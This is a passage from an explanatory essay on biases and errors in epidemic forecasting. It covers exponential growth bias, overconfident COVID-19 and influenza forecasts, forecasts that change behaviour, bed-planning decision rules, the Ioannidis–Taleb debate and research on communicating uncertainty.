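| Cases if they grow by 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Cases if they double every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |
| Cases prevented by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day | 8,600 | 986,330 |
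| Cases prevented by slowing doubling from 3 to 8 days | 82,000 | 984,271 |

People's median guess was 17 times higher when they were told that cases doubled every 3 days than when they were told that cases grew 26% a day, although the two rates are almost the same. They underestimated the benefit of slowing the epidemic even more than they underestimated the epidemic itself. Exponential growth bias therefore makes people too optimistic about an uncontrolled outbreak and too pessimistic about what restrictions can achieve.

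Knowing about the bias does not protect people from it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants who had to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, yet they showed the bias themselves. Logarithmic charts, which show exponential growth as a straight line, may help more. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* that these charts made people's estimates much more accurate.

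A straight-line forecast is also too low when an epidemic is shrinking. If weekly cases start at 10,000 and halve every week, they fall to 2,500 after two weeks, but someone who subtracts 5,000 each week expects none. The experiments did not test this, but it would lead people to expect a wave to end too early.

Exponential growth bias is probably one reason the British and German public predicted so few infections and deaths in spring 2020. It can't explain the errors of professional models, whose equations already include exponential growth.

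### Optimism about one's own future

*Optimism bias* is the tendency to underestimate the chance of bad events and overestimate the chance of good ones. One proposed cause is that people learn more from good news than from bad. Suppose a woman learns that the average risk of some illness is 30%. This is good news if she had put her own risk at 50%, and bad news if she had put it at 10%. She updates optimistically if she would lower her estimate by 10 points in the first case but raise it by only 5 in the second.

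*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of such a test, which used 40 unpleasant life events and was given to 123 people in France. Separate groups of about 30 people took it before the pandemic (October 2019), during the first lockdown, in May 2021, and after the state of emergency ended in June 2022. The bias was present in the first and last groups but absent in the two tested during the pandemic.

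During the pandemic, people adjusted their estimates about half a standard deviation less after good news, while their response to bad news did not change significantly. eLife's *Positive outlooks*, a plain-language summary of the study, suggests that people who feel threatened may lose their ability to focus on good news. Twenty-eight people from the 2019 group repeated the test during the first lockdown, with a similar result. However, everyone tested during the pandemic took part online, while the others came to a laboratory, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

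Researchers also disagree about whether unequal updating is real. Critics have argued that it is an artefact of the method, but Garrett and Sharot (2017) dispute this in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. If the critics are right, the same pattern should appear for neutral events, where no news is good or bad. One team reported finding it in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to repeat that result.

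These studies mostly concern people's own risks, which is the more important limitation for pandemic forecasts. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that when people estimated risks for the whole population, their prior beliefs could account for the unequal updating.

People can also be optimistic about themselves and pessimistic about everyone else. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, surveyed 1,145 Americans in late March 2020. About 36% thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19 than others of their age and gender, and 19% thought they were more likely. Yet 90% considered the virus a serious danger to the population. Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that people in Britain,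 the United States and Germany were similarly optimistic about their chances of catching the virus and infecting others, but not about their chances of severe symptoms.

Optimism bias is therefore a weak explanation for low predictions of national death tolls. It fits better with Americans' predictions of when their own lives would return to normal, which were too hopeful even in May 2021. That same month, however, French participants showed no optimistic updating. Both findings can be true, because they come from different countries and a person can start out too hopeful but still learn equally from good and bad news.

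### Extending the current trend

Most forecasting models rely heavily on recent growth, which keeps changing during a wave. Suppose a simple model assumes that last week's growth will continue for two more weeks. If cases doubled last week, for example, it multiplies the latest count by four. In an invented wave that peaks at 5,400 cases a week, it would produce these forecasts:

| Forecast made in | Latest weekly count | Growth over past week | Forecast for two weeks later | Outcome |
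|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 1,200 | ×1.2 | 1,728 | 3,600 |
| Week 3 | 1,800 | ×1.5 | 4,050 | 5,400 |
| Week 4 | 3,600 | ×2 | 14,400 | 5,400 |
| Week 5 | 5,400 | ×1.5 | 12,150 | 3,780 |
| Week 6 | 5,400 | ×1 | 5,400 | 1,890 |

The forecasts from weeks 2 and 3 are too low because growth is still speeding up. From week 4 on, they are too high because growth is slowing down. The same method produces optimistic errors and then pessimistic ones, without any change in the forecasters' mood or motives.

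Real forecasts followed much the same pattern. Lopez and colleagues checked 9.7 million forecasts of American case counts, which 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. The teams generally predicted too few cases as waves grew and too many as they shrank. They predicted increases most often for weeks when cases turned out to be peaking.

The teams were also far too confident. In the growth phases, their 95% intervals contained less than 50% of outcomes, and over the whole period, no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level. For states, only 7 of 22 teams did better than a baseline whose median forecast was always that cases would stay the same. This baseline beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling quickly, because its intervals were wider.

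Influenza forecasts have the same weakness, so the novelty of COVID-19 can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of American hospital admissions. In the second season, weekly admissions climbed from about 1,000 in early autumn to 26,600 in early December, then dropped to 3,000 by the end of January. Over the season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In the worst weeks, these figures fell to 29% and 15%.

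Mathis and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be too low during steep rises and too high during steep falls, especially when the timing of the peak is uncertain. If half the models predict a peak next week and half predict it a month later, the combined forecast lies between them and is too low if the rise continues. From October to January, only one entry had 95% intervals that contained more than 80% of outcomes. It relied on human judgment and had too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation.

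Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases that they had made for the Australian government from July 2020 to December 2022. Their forecasts were more often too low than too high two to four weeks before a peak, but tended to be too high from a week before the peak to a week after it. In the first Omicron wave, the team predicted the peaks about two weeks too late, partly because school holidays reduced contact between people and the share of infections that were reported changed rapidly.

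Modellers could reduce such errors by including people's reactions in their models. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) points out that when a government announces restrictions, the patterns in earlier data stop holding, so models that rely on those patterns fail when officials most need a forecast. But reactions are hard to estimate from case counts early in an outbreak, according to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026).

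### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

People also react to the forecasts themselves. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) treats this as the main difference between disease and weather forecasting, since a rain forecast does not affect the rain.

Suppose an outbreak will kill 10,000 people if nobody changes their behaviour, and every 1,000 deaths in a published forecast prompt precautions that save 600 lives. Then

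deaths = 10,000 − 0.6 × forecast.

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 10,000 deaths, only 4,000 people die, and her forecast looks two and a half times too high. If she publishes 4,000, people relax and 7,600 die. Only a forecast of 6,250 matches the number of deaths that follow it.

In the early twentieth century, the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that such feedback made economic forecasts invalid. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes. To do so in an epidemic, the forecaster would need to know how strongly people will react (0.6 in the example).

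Sometimes no single forecast can be correct once the government responds to it. Suppose the government will lock down only if the forecast exceeds 5,000 deaths, and that 1,000 people will die with a lockdown and 10,000 without one. Any forecast above 5,000 leads to 1,000 deaths, and any other forecast leads to 10,000, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a similar case the "prophet's dilemma". They propose giving a separate number for each response, as scenario projections do. Here, the forecast would be 1,000 deaths with a lockdown and 10,000 without, which is correct whatever the government does.

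Such a forecast is hard to score because only half of it can ever be checked. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally don't reward honesty in this situation. For example, a forecaster may know exactly how many people will die with a lockdown but be unsure how many will die without one. She can push the government into a lockdown by exaggerating the second number, and then only her accurate number can be scored.

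Exaggerating a forecast might even save lives. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an epidemic in which people reduce their contacts when a forecast predicts a high peak. Reacting to accurate forecasts lowered the peak by about 12%, compared with 8% if people reacted only to current infections. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. If people reacted too slowly, the forecast made little difference. Each case in the simulation initially infected ten others, so these percentages are not estimates for COVID-19.

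Record and Pershing ask whether an accurate forecast is still the better choice if a more frightening one would save more lives. They also note that trust builds up over a series of forecasts, which is a reason not to exaggerate. People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

A forecaster can always claim that her warning prevented the disaster, so such claims need evidence that people changed their behaviour because of the forecast, and by enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Record and Pershing observe that Britain and the United States took major national action only after the Imperial College projections came out. But the epidemic was also visibly widespread by then, so the projections may be only part of the reason they acted.

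Feedback also cannot explain every kind of error. It can make a gloomy forecast too high or a hopeful one too low, but not the reverse. It has little time to affect a forecast for next week, because infections take days to appear in case counts. It also has little effect on quantities that barely depend on behaviour, such as the death rate among the ill. In 2009, British planners' upper figure for swine flu implied a rate about six times the actual one, but keeping people apart would have changed the number who fell ill much more than the share who died.

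### What forecasters gain and lose

Some critics suspect that modellers exaggerate because they suffer little for false alarms. An opinion piece from BI Norwegian Business School (May 2020) argued that modellers keep their reputations when their predictions fail, while entrepreneurs who fail lose money and jobs. It cited Neil Ferguson, who had warned of up to 200 million deaths from bird flu and was still advising on COVID-19. It reported that all the widely publicised pandemic models it had found from the past 50 years were far too pessimistic, and argued that if errors were random, about half would be too optimistic.

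The charge has some merit, since a warning attracts attention at once and people may have forgotten it by the time it proves wrong. But the evidence in the piece is weak. The IHME model was widely reported, and the American death toll had passed the model's April estimate of about 60,000 two weeks before the piece appeared. The piece also described COVID-19's death rates as typical of a bad influenza season, but the disease killed more than 330,000 Americans that year. Unbiased forecasters would also not necessarily overestimate and underestimate equally often, since those who report means overestimate more often than not.

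Many of the most alarming numbers were also hypothetical scenarios rather than forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* answers a similar criticism by Vikram Patel of Harvard, who blamed modellers' "mountains of dead bodies" for panic. It replies that modellers calculated those deaths for an epidemic without any intervention, often as a worst case, and that good models had explicit assumptions. It concedes that modellers could have added that this worst case would never happen in practice.

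Political incentives can favour low numbers instead. In *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, Shefrin (2020) argues that wishful reasoning and group pressure made the White House too optimistic. President Trump faced an election in November and wanted the economy to reopen. A small group of aides developed the policy, and Deborah Birx was the only public health official among them. In April, she argued that American cases would probably decline steadily, as Italy's had. IHME's low estimate supported the case for reopening, although the institute's director publicly warned that reopening too soon would cause more deaths. Shefrin shows that the low numbers suited the White House, but he does not show that political pressure changed IHME's calculations.

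Confident forecasters can get more media attention, whether their predictions are hopeful or gloomy. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the political experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. If the same is true of epidemiologists, the public will hear too many forecasts with overly narrow ranges, some too low and some too high.

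Forecasters do sometimes face consequences for predicting too low. The CDC stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021 because they had repeatedly been unreliable during surges. The last set it posted underestimated the Omicron wave, and in most places the eventual case counts fell outside the 95% intervals.

### Correcting for a known lean

A reader who knows why a prediction is likely to be wrong can often improve it. For example, someone who has guessed next month's cases directly can instead work through the doublings one at a time, and someone using a model during an accelerating rise can allow for numbers above the model's interval.

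A fixed correction fails within a single wave, just as it does from one epidemic to the next. In the invented wave, doubling every forecast would raise the week 2 forecast to 3,456, close to the outcome of 3,600, but it would also raise the week 4 forecast to 28,800, more than five times the outcome. Halving every forecast would improve the week 4 forecast but reduce the week 2 forecast to 864, less than a quarter of the outcome.

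Forecasters could adjust for the phase of the wave instead, for example by giving more weight to models that do well during rises, as Mathis and colleagues suggest. But nobody knows for certain when a wave is about to turn, and adjusting upwards just before a peak would make the overshoot worse.

Evidence other than recent case counts can improve a forecast. In early June 2022, Moss and colleagues forecast falling cases in every Australian state and territory, in line with recent counts. On 16 June they received genetic data from New South Wales showing that the BA.5 variant was spreading faster than its predecessors. They then forecast rising cases everywhere, although the counts still showed no increase. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. A general rule to be more pessimistic would also have raised the June forecast, but it would have raised the January forecasts too,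 which already placed the Omicron peaks too late.

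## Planning for bad outcomes without believing them likely

A health department can prepare for a severe wave that it considers unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. How much it should prepare depends on the probability of such a wave and the consequences of preparing too little or too much.

### How many beds to order

Suppose a hospital must decide how many extra beds to set up for next month's wave. Its forecaster predicts a median of 200 patients and a 10% chance of more than 400. An idle bed wastes money, but a missing bed is nine times as bad because a patient goes without care.

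If the hospital has already planned for *q* beds, one more bed saves nine units if more than *q* patients arrive and wastes one unit if they don't. At 200 beds, each has a probability of 50%, so the next bed saves 4.5 units on average and wastes 0.5. At 400 beds, the next one saves 10% × 9 = 0.9 units and wastes 90% × 1 = 0.9, so the hospital should stop there. In general, the cheapest plan covers demand up to the percentile

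shortage cost / (shortage cost + idle cost),

which here is 9/10, or the 90th percentile. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, because a newspaper seller faces the same choice every morning.

The table shows how the order changes with the cost ratio, assuming that the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve. This assumption produces the lopsided range typical of epidemics.

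| Cost of a missing bed, in idle beds | Percentile to plan for | Beds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25th | 139 |
| 1 | 50th | 200 |
| 3 | 75th | 288 |
| 9 | 90th | 400 |
| 19 | 95th | 487 |
| 99 | 99th | 704 |

At a ratio of nine, ordering 400 beds costs about 300 units on average, half as much as ordering the median of 200. But nine times out of ten, some of the 400 beds will be empty, so the hospital will usually seem to have ordered too many.

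The forecaster should not raise her forecast as a precaution. If she reports a median of 400 instead of 200, with a range of the same shape, the planner will apply the rule to the raised forecast and order 800 beds. This costs about 577 units on average, nearly as much as the 602 for ordering only 200 beds.

Overconfident forecasts cause the opposite problem. If the forecaster's bell curve should have been twice as wide, her 90th percentile is really the 74th, so 400 beds are too few. This is a serious risk during surges, when the forecasts that Lopez and colleagues checked were far too confident.

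The rule also assumes that the hospital orders beds only once and that every missing bed does the same harm. A hospital that can open more beds within days can start with fewer, while one where overcrowding would endanger other patients needs more.

### When experts dispute the probabilities

Planners can't calculate a percentile if experts disagree about the whole distribution. Several decision rules need less information, but they can lead to different plans. Suppose a region is choosing between building nothing, building a small ward for $20 million and building a field hospital for $50 million. The costs below, in millions of dollars, include construction and losses from the epidemic.

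| Plan | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Average | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra ward | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Small ward | 20 | 25 | 85 | 43 | 85 | 25 |
| Field hospital | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53 | 60 | 50 |

Under *Laplace's rule*, the planner treats the three scenarios as equally likely and picks the option with the lowest average cost, so the region builds nothing. As with any use of equal odds, the result depends on how she divides the outcomes. If she splits the severe scenario into two with the same costs, the averages become 55, 53.75 and 55, and she picks the small ward instead.

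Under *maximin*, planners choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the field hospital, since it never costs more than 60. Splitting a scenario does not change the choice. However, planners following maximin would choose the field hospital even if the chance of a severe epidemic were one in a million. Britain's reasonable worst case avoids this problem only because officials first judge which extremes are too improbable to include.

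*Minimax regret* selects the plan with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the scenario that occurs. If the region builds nothing and the epidemic is severe, its cost is 100 instead of 60, a regret of 40. The small ward has the lowest maximum regret, at 25. The recommendation can depend on plans that nobody would choose. If the field hospital becomes unavailable, the lowest possible cost in a severe epidemic rises from 60 to 85. The maximum regret is then 15 for building nothing and 20 for the small ward, so the recommendation changes to building nothing.

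A fourth approach is to calculate the expected cost for every probability that the experts consider reasonable. Suppose they agree that the mild and moderate scenarios are equally likely and disagree only about the severe one. Building nothing has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a severe epidemic is below 45%, the small ward if it is between 45% and 52%, and the field hospital if it is above 52%. If the experts' estimates run from 10% to 30%, building nothing is cheapest under all of them, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

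If the estimates run from 10% to 50%, the best plan depends on which expert is right. A cautious planner can then find each plan's highest expected cost within that range and choose the plan for which it is lowest, in this case the small ward. With a range of 0 to 100%, this method gives the same answer as maximin. It is therefore a compromise between trusting one probability and ignoring probabilities altogether, although someone still has to decide which estimates are reasonable.

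Higher stakes can justify preparing for much less likely events. If the losses in a severe epidemic were ten times as large and building costs stayed the same, the field hospital would be the cheapest option at any probability above about 5%. The region would then have good reason to build it even if it were 90% confident that the severe epidemic would not happen.

### The exchange between Ioannidis and Taleb

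In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published a debate between John Ioannidis, whose March essay had warned about unreliable data, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events. Both sides then wrote articles for the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that both thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on single-number forecasts at all.

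*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) argues that exaggerated forecasts led to harmful decisions. In one example, a Massachusetts General Hospital model projected over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. A June draft by Ioannidis and colleagues gives two examples from hospital planning. New York's governor had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. In Tennessee, a model's estimate of the beds needed at the peak fell from 15,500 to 1,232 in about a week.

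An empty bed does not prove that a hospital planned badly, since a good plan usually leaves some beds empty. But Tennessee's forecast was cut by 92% in a week, which suggests that the original was poor. Ioannidis and colleagues' lists of forecasts for hospital beds and reopening include only those they judged too high, so the lists can't show how often forecasts were too low. One of the listed forecasts came true. On 10 June, Ashish Jha of Harvard predicted that the American death toll would pass 200,000 in September. Their draft counted this against him because daily deaths had fallen, but daily deaths rose again, and the toll passed 200,000 on 22 September.

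Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that critics who complain about missed predictions are asking the wrong question. Deaths from epidemics are *heavy-tailed* (they say "fat-tailed"), meaning that enormous tolls are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. In their model, the probability that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α) when *x* is large. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

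If the tail exponent α is 1 and every epidemic in the record kills at least 1,000 people, half of them kill fewer than 2,000. Epidemics that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people add about 2,300 deaths to the mean, and so does every further tenfold range, so the mean is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb analysed 72 historical epidemics and estimated that α was below 1, in which case each range adds more than the one before. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. But it depends mostly on disasters larger than nearly all of those in the record, so the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to it.

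Uncertain growth rates can produce such a tail. Suppose the probability that the daily growth rate exceeds *y* is e^(−λ*y*). For cases to grow more than *x*-fold in *t* days, the rate must exceed (ln *x*)/*t*, which has probability *x*^(−λ/*t*). This is a heavy tail with α = λ/*t*, and it gets heavier the longer the epidemic grows unchecked.

The bed rule still works when demand is heavy-tailed, because it depends on a percentile of demand rather than the mean. But it can fail if losses multiply once hospitals are full. Taleb and colleagues point out that overwhelmed hospitals in Lombardy and New York also displaced patients with other critical conditions.

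#### Disagreements about facts

Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are the most noticed in history, and that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths may have gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues reply that they study extremes on purpose, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics give similar values of α. These samples show that the result does not depend on a few unusual epidemics, but they can't reveal outbreaks missing from the list.

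Small outbreaks missing from the historical record matter much more for judging a new cluster of cases than for judging a pandemic that is already large. If historians missed nine out of ten outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths, all of them fairly small, the probability that an outbreak which passes 1,000 deaths goes on to kill more than a million would be a tenth of what the record suggests. But the probability that an outbreak which has already killed a million reaches ten million would be unchanged.

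They also disagree about whether evidence reduces the danger of extremes. Ioannidis and colleagues accept acting on extreme forecasts early on, but think planners should abandon implausible ones as data accumulate. Taleb and colleagues answer that the scale of the distribution may change but its tail does not, partly because viruses mutate. For a single epidemic, Ioannidis and colleagues have the better argument. If about 1% of infected people die, a country of 330 million can't lose 50 million to the disease. A deadlier variant could change that, but planners would still have to judge how likely one was.

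There is less disagreement about single-number forecasts than the articles' titles suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues say serious modellers would use a full probability distribution for lopsided outcomes. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both articles in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that forecasting whole distributions is very hard.

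#### Disagreements about costs

Taleb compared waiting for more evidence to waiting for an accident before putting on a seat belt. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a seat belt costs almost nothing, so it should be compared to washing hands or wearing masks where appropriate. They compared a long, strict lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house.

Their list of harms includes heart-attack patients who stayed away from hospitals, delayed cancer treatment, worse mental health and interrupted childhood vaccinations. Tennessee's hospitals expected to lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June 2020 because of limits on surgery and a steep drop in patients. The draft also cites a projection that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. This is also a scenario projection, so it calls for the same caution as projections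 of COVID-19 deaths.

Some of these harms would have occurred without forecasts or lockdowns. Taleb and colleagues note that restaurants in Sweden lost many customers without a lockdown, because people chose to isolate themselves. Some patients would also have avoided hospitals for fear of infection, regardless of the forecasts. To measure the harm from over-preparing, researchers would have to compare what happened with outcomes in a country where the virus spread but the government did less. Comparing with life before the pandemic overstates that harm.

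Taleb and colleagues reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks that could end in ruin. They use the example of Russian roulette, where an average over many games is no use to a player who dies in one of them. A 1% annual chance of ruin leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). This is a good argument for spending heavily to prevent extinction or the collapse of a society. Whether it applied to COVID-19 depends on how likely the disease was to cause either.

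Ioannidis and colleagues reply that there is no single worst case, and ask whether society should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance, a 0.001% chance or an even smaller one. They also want planners who consider extreme numbers of COVID-19 deaths to consider the extreme harms of their own measures, rather than compare a worst case for the disease with an average case for the measures.

Despite the hostile tone, the two sides gave similar advice for the start of a pandemic. Ioannidis and colleagues say an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. Taleb and colleagues say lockdowns result from failing to quarantine travellers early, and accept that lockdowns can do lasting damage. Both groups recommend masks and fewer large gatherings. Their main policy disagreement is over how quickly to relax restrictions once better data arrive.

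#### Who sets the alarm

Taleb also attacked forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for events. A planner given a correct 2% chance of more than a million deaths, for example, still doesn't know whether to expect one million or fifty million if it happens. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the forecaster's job is to estimate probabilities and the policymaker's is to decide how high a probability must be to trigger an alarm.

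More accurate forecasts let a policymaker catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based on earlier tournaments, a policymaker who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases if she relies on the best forecasters, and in 67% if she relies on ordinary ones. To catch 99%, she must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases with the best forecasters and 96% with ordinary ones. However accurate the forecasts are, she must still decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to catch more threats.

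Tetlock and colleagues argue that precaution depends on probabilities even when its supporters do not state them. Without a way to dismiss far-fetched stories, anyone could block any technology by telling a frightening one. But they concede that nobody knows how well tournament methods work for very rare events, since most tournament questions concerned events with a probability between 10% and 90%.

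They also ask what an American president would have done if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. In the hospital example with tenfold losses, the cheapest plan would have changed from building nothing to building the field hospital, even though a severe epidemic would still have been unlikely.

### What people want from forecasters

Leaders sometimes assume that the public wants hope. In five studies in April 2020, the psychologists Miller, Park and Windschitl asked a total of 584 Americans recruited online whether people should overestimate, underestimate or accurately estimate the chances of various events (*Lay Attitudes about Optimism in the Face of a Pandemic*, 2020). The events included catching COVID-19, a shortage of respirators and a vaccine within a year, and the people making the estimates ranged from a close friend to a political leader.

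Miller, Strueder and colleagues' *Do people desire optimism from others during a novel global crisis?* (2023) reports that participants generally did not want optimistic estimates. They wanted others to overestimate the probability of bad outcomes that worried them a great deal, but preferred accuracy for good outcomes. Their preferences were the same whether the estimate came from a relative or a public official. Participants often explained that a pessimistic estimate would encourage people to protect themselves.

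Whether people recommend optimism depends on how researchers ask. In *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, Miller, Park and colleagues found that participants thought others should be optimistic, feel optimistic and even think optimistically about good events, but should not overestimate how likely those events were. A leader can therefore sound hopeful without lowering the forecast.

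The preference for pessimistic estimates is understandable, but it confuses the forecast with the plan. Participants wanted people to take precautions, and the bed rule already provides for precautions when the forecast is accurate. An exaggerated forecast adds a second safety margin that the planner may not know about. The studies recorded what a fairly small online sample said at the start of a crisis, and did not test whether people would keep trusting an official whose warnings repeatedly proved too high.

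### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

An accurate forecast has to include a range, and officials may fear that a range makes them look incompetent. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read, without a range, that the percentage was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

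The numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement reduced trust in both. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had similarly little effect when the numbers were projections of future deaths.

Other research also mostly suggests that honesty about uncertainty does little harm. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 showed no significant effect. In a German survey, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, most respondents preferred open communication of uncertainty about COVID-19. Messages that expressed uncertainty seemed especially effective at motivating people who were sceptical of the government's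 measures.

The effect could differ between people even if its average is near zero. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) report that it depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). But van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found no such dependence in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*).

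The source of the uncertainty may matter as well. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts had a negative effect of 0.12. These tiny effects suggest that a health department may do slightly better to publish one combined range than several competing models, as long as the range reflects the differences between the models.

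The main evidence that communicating uncertainty can do harm comes from five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could reduce trust in science in some contexts. Playing the uncertainty down could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but when the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall.
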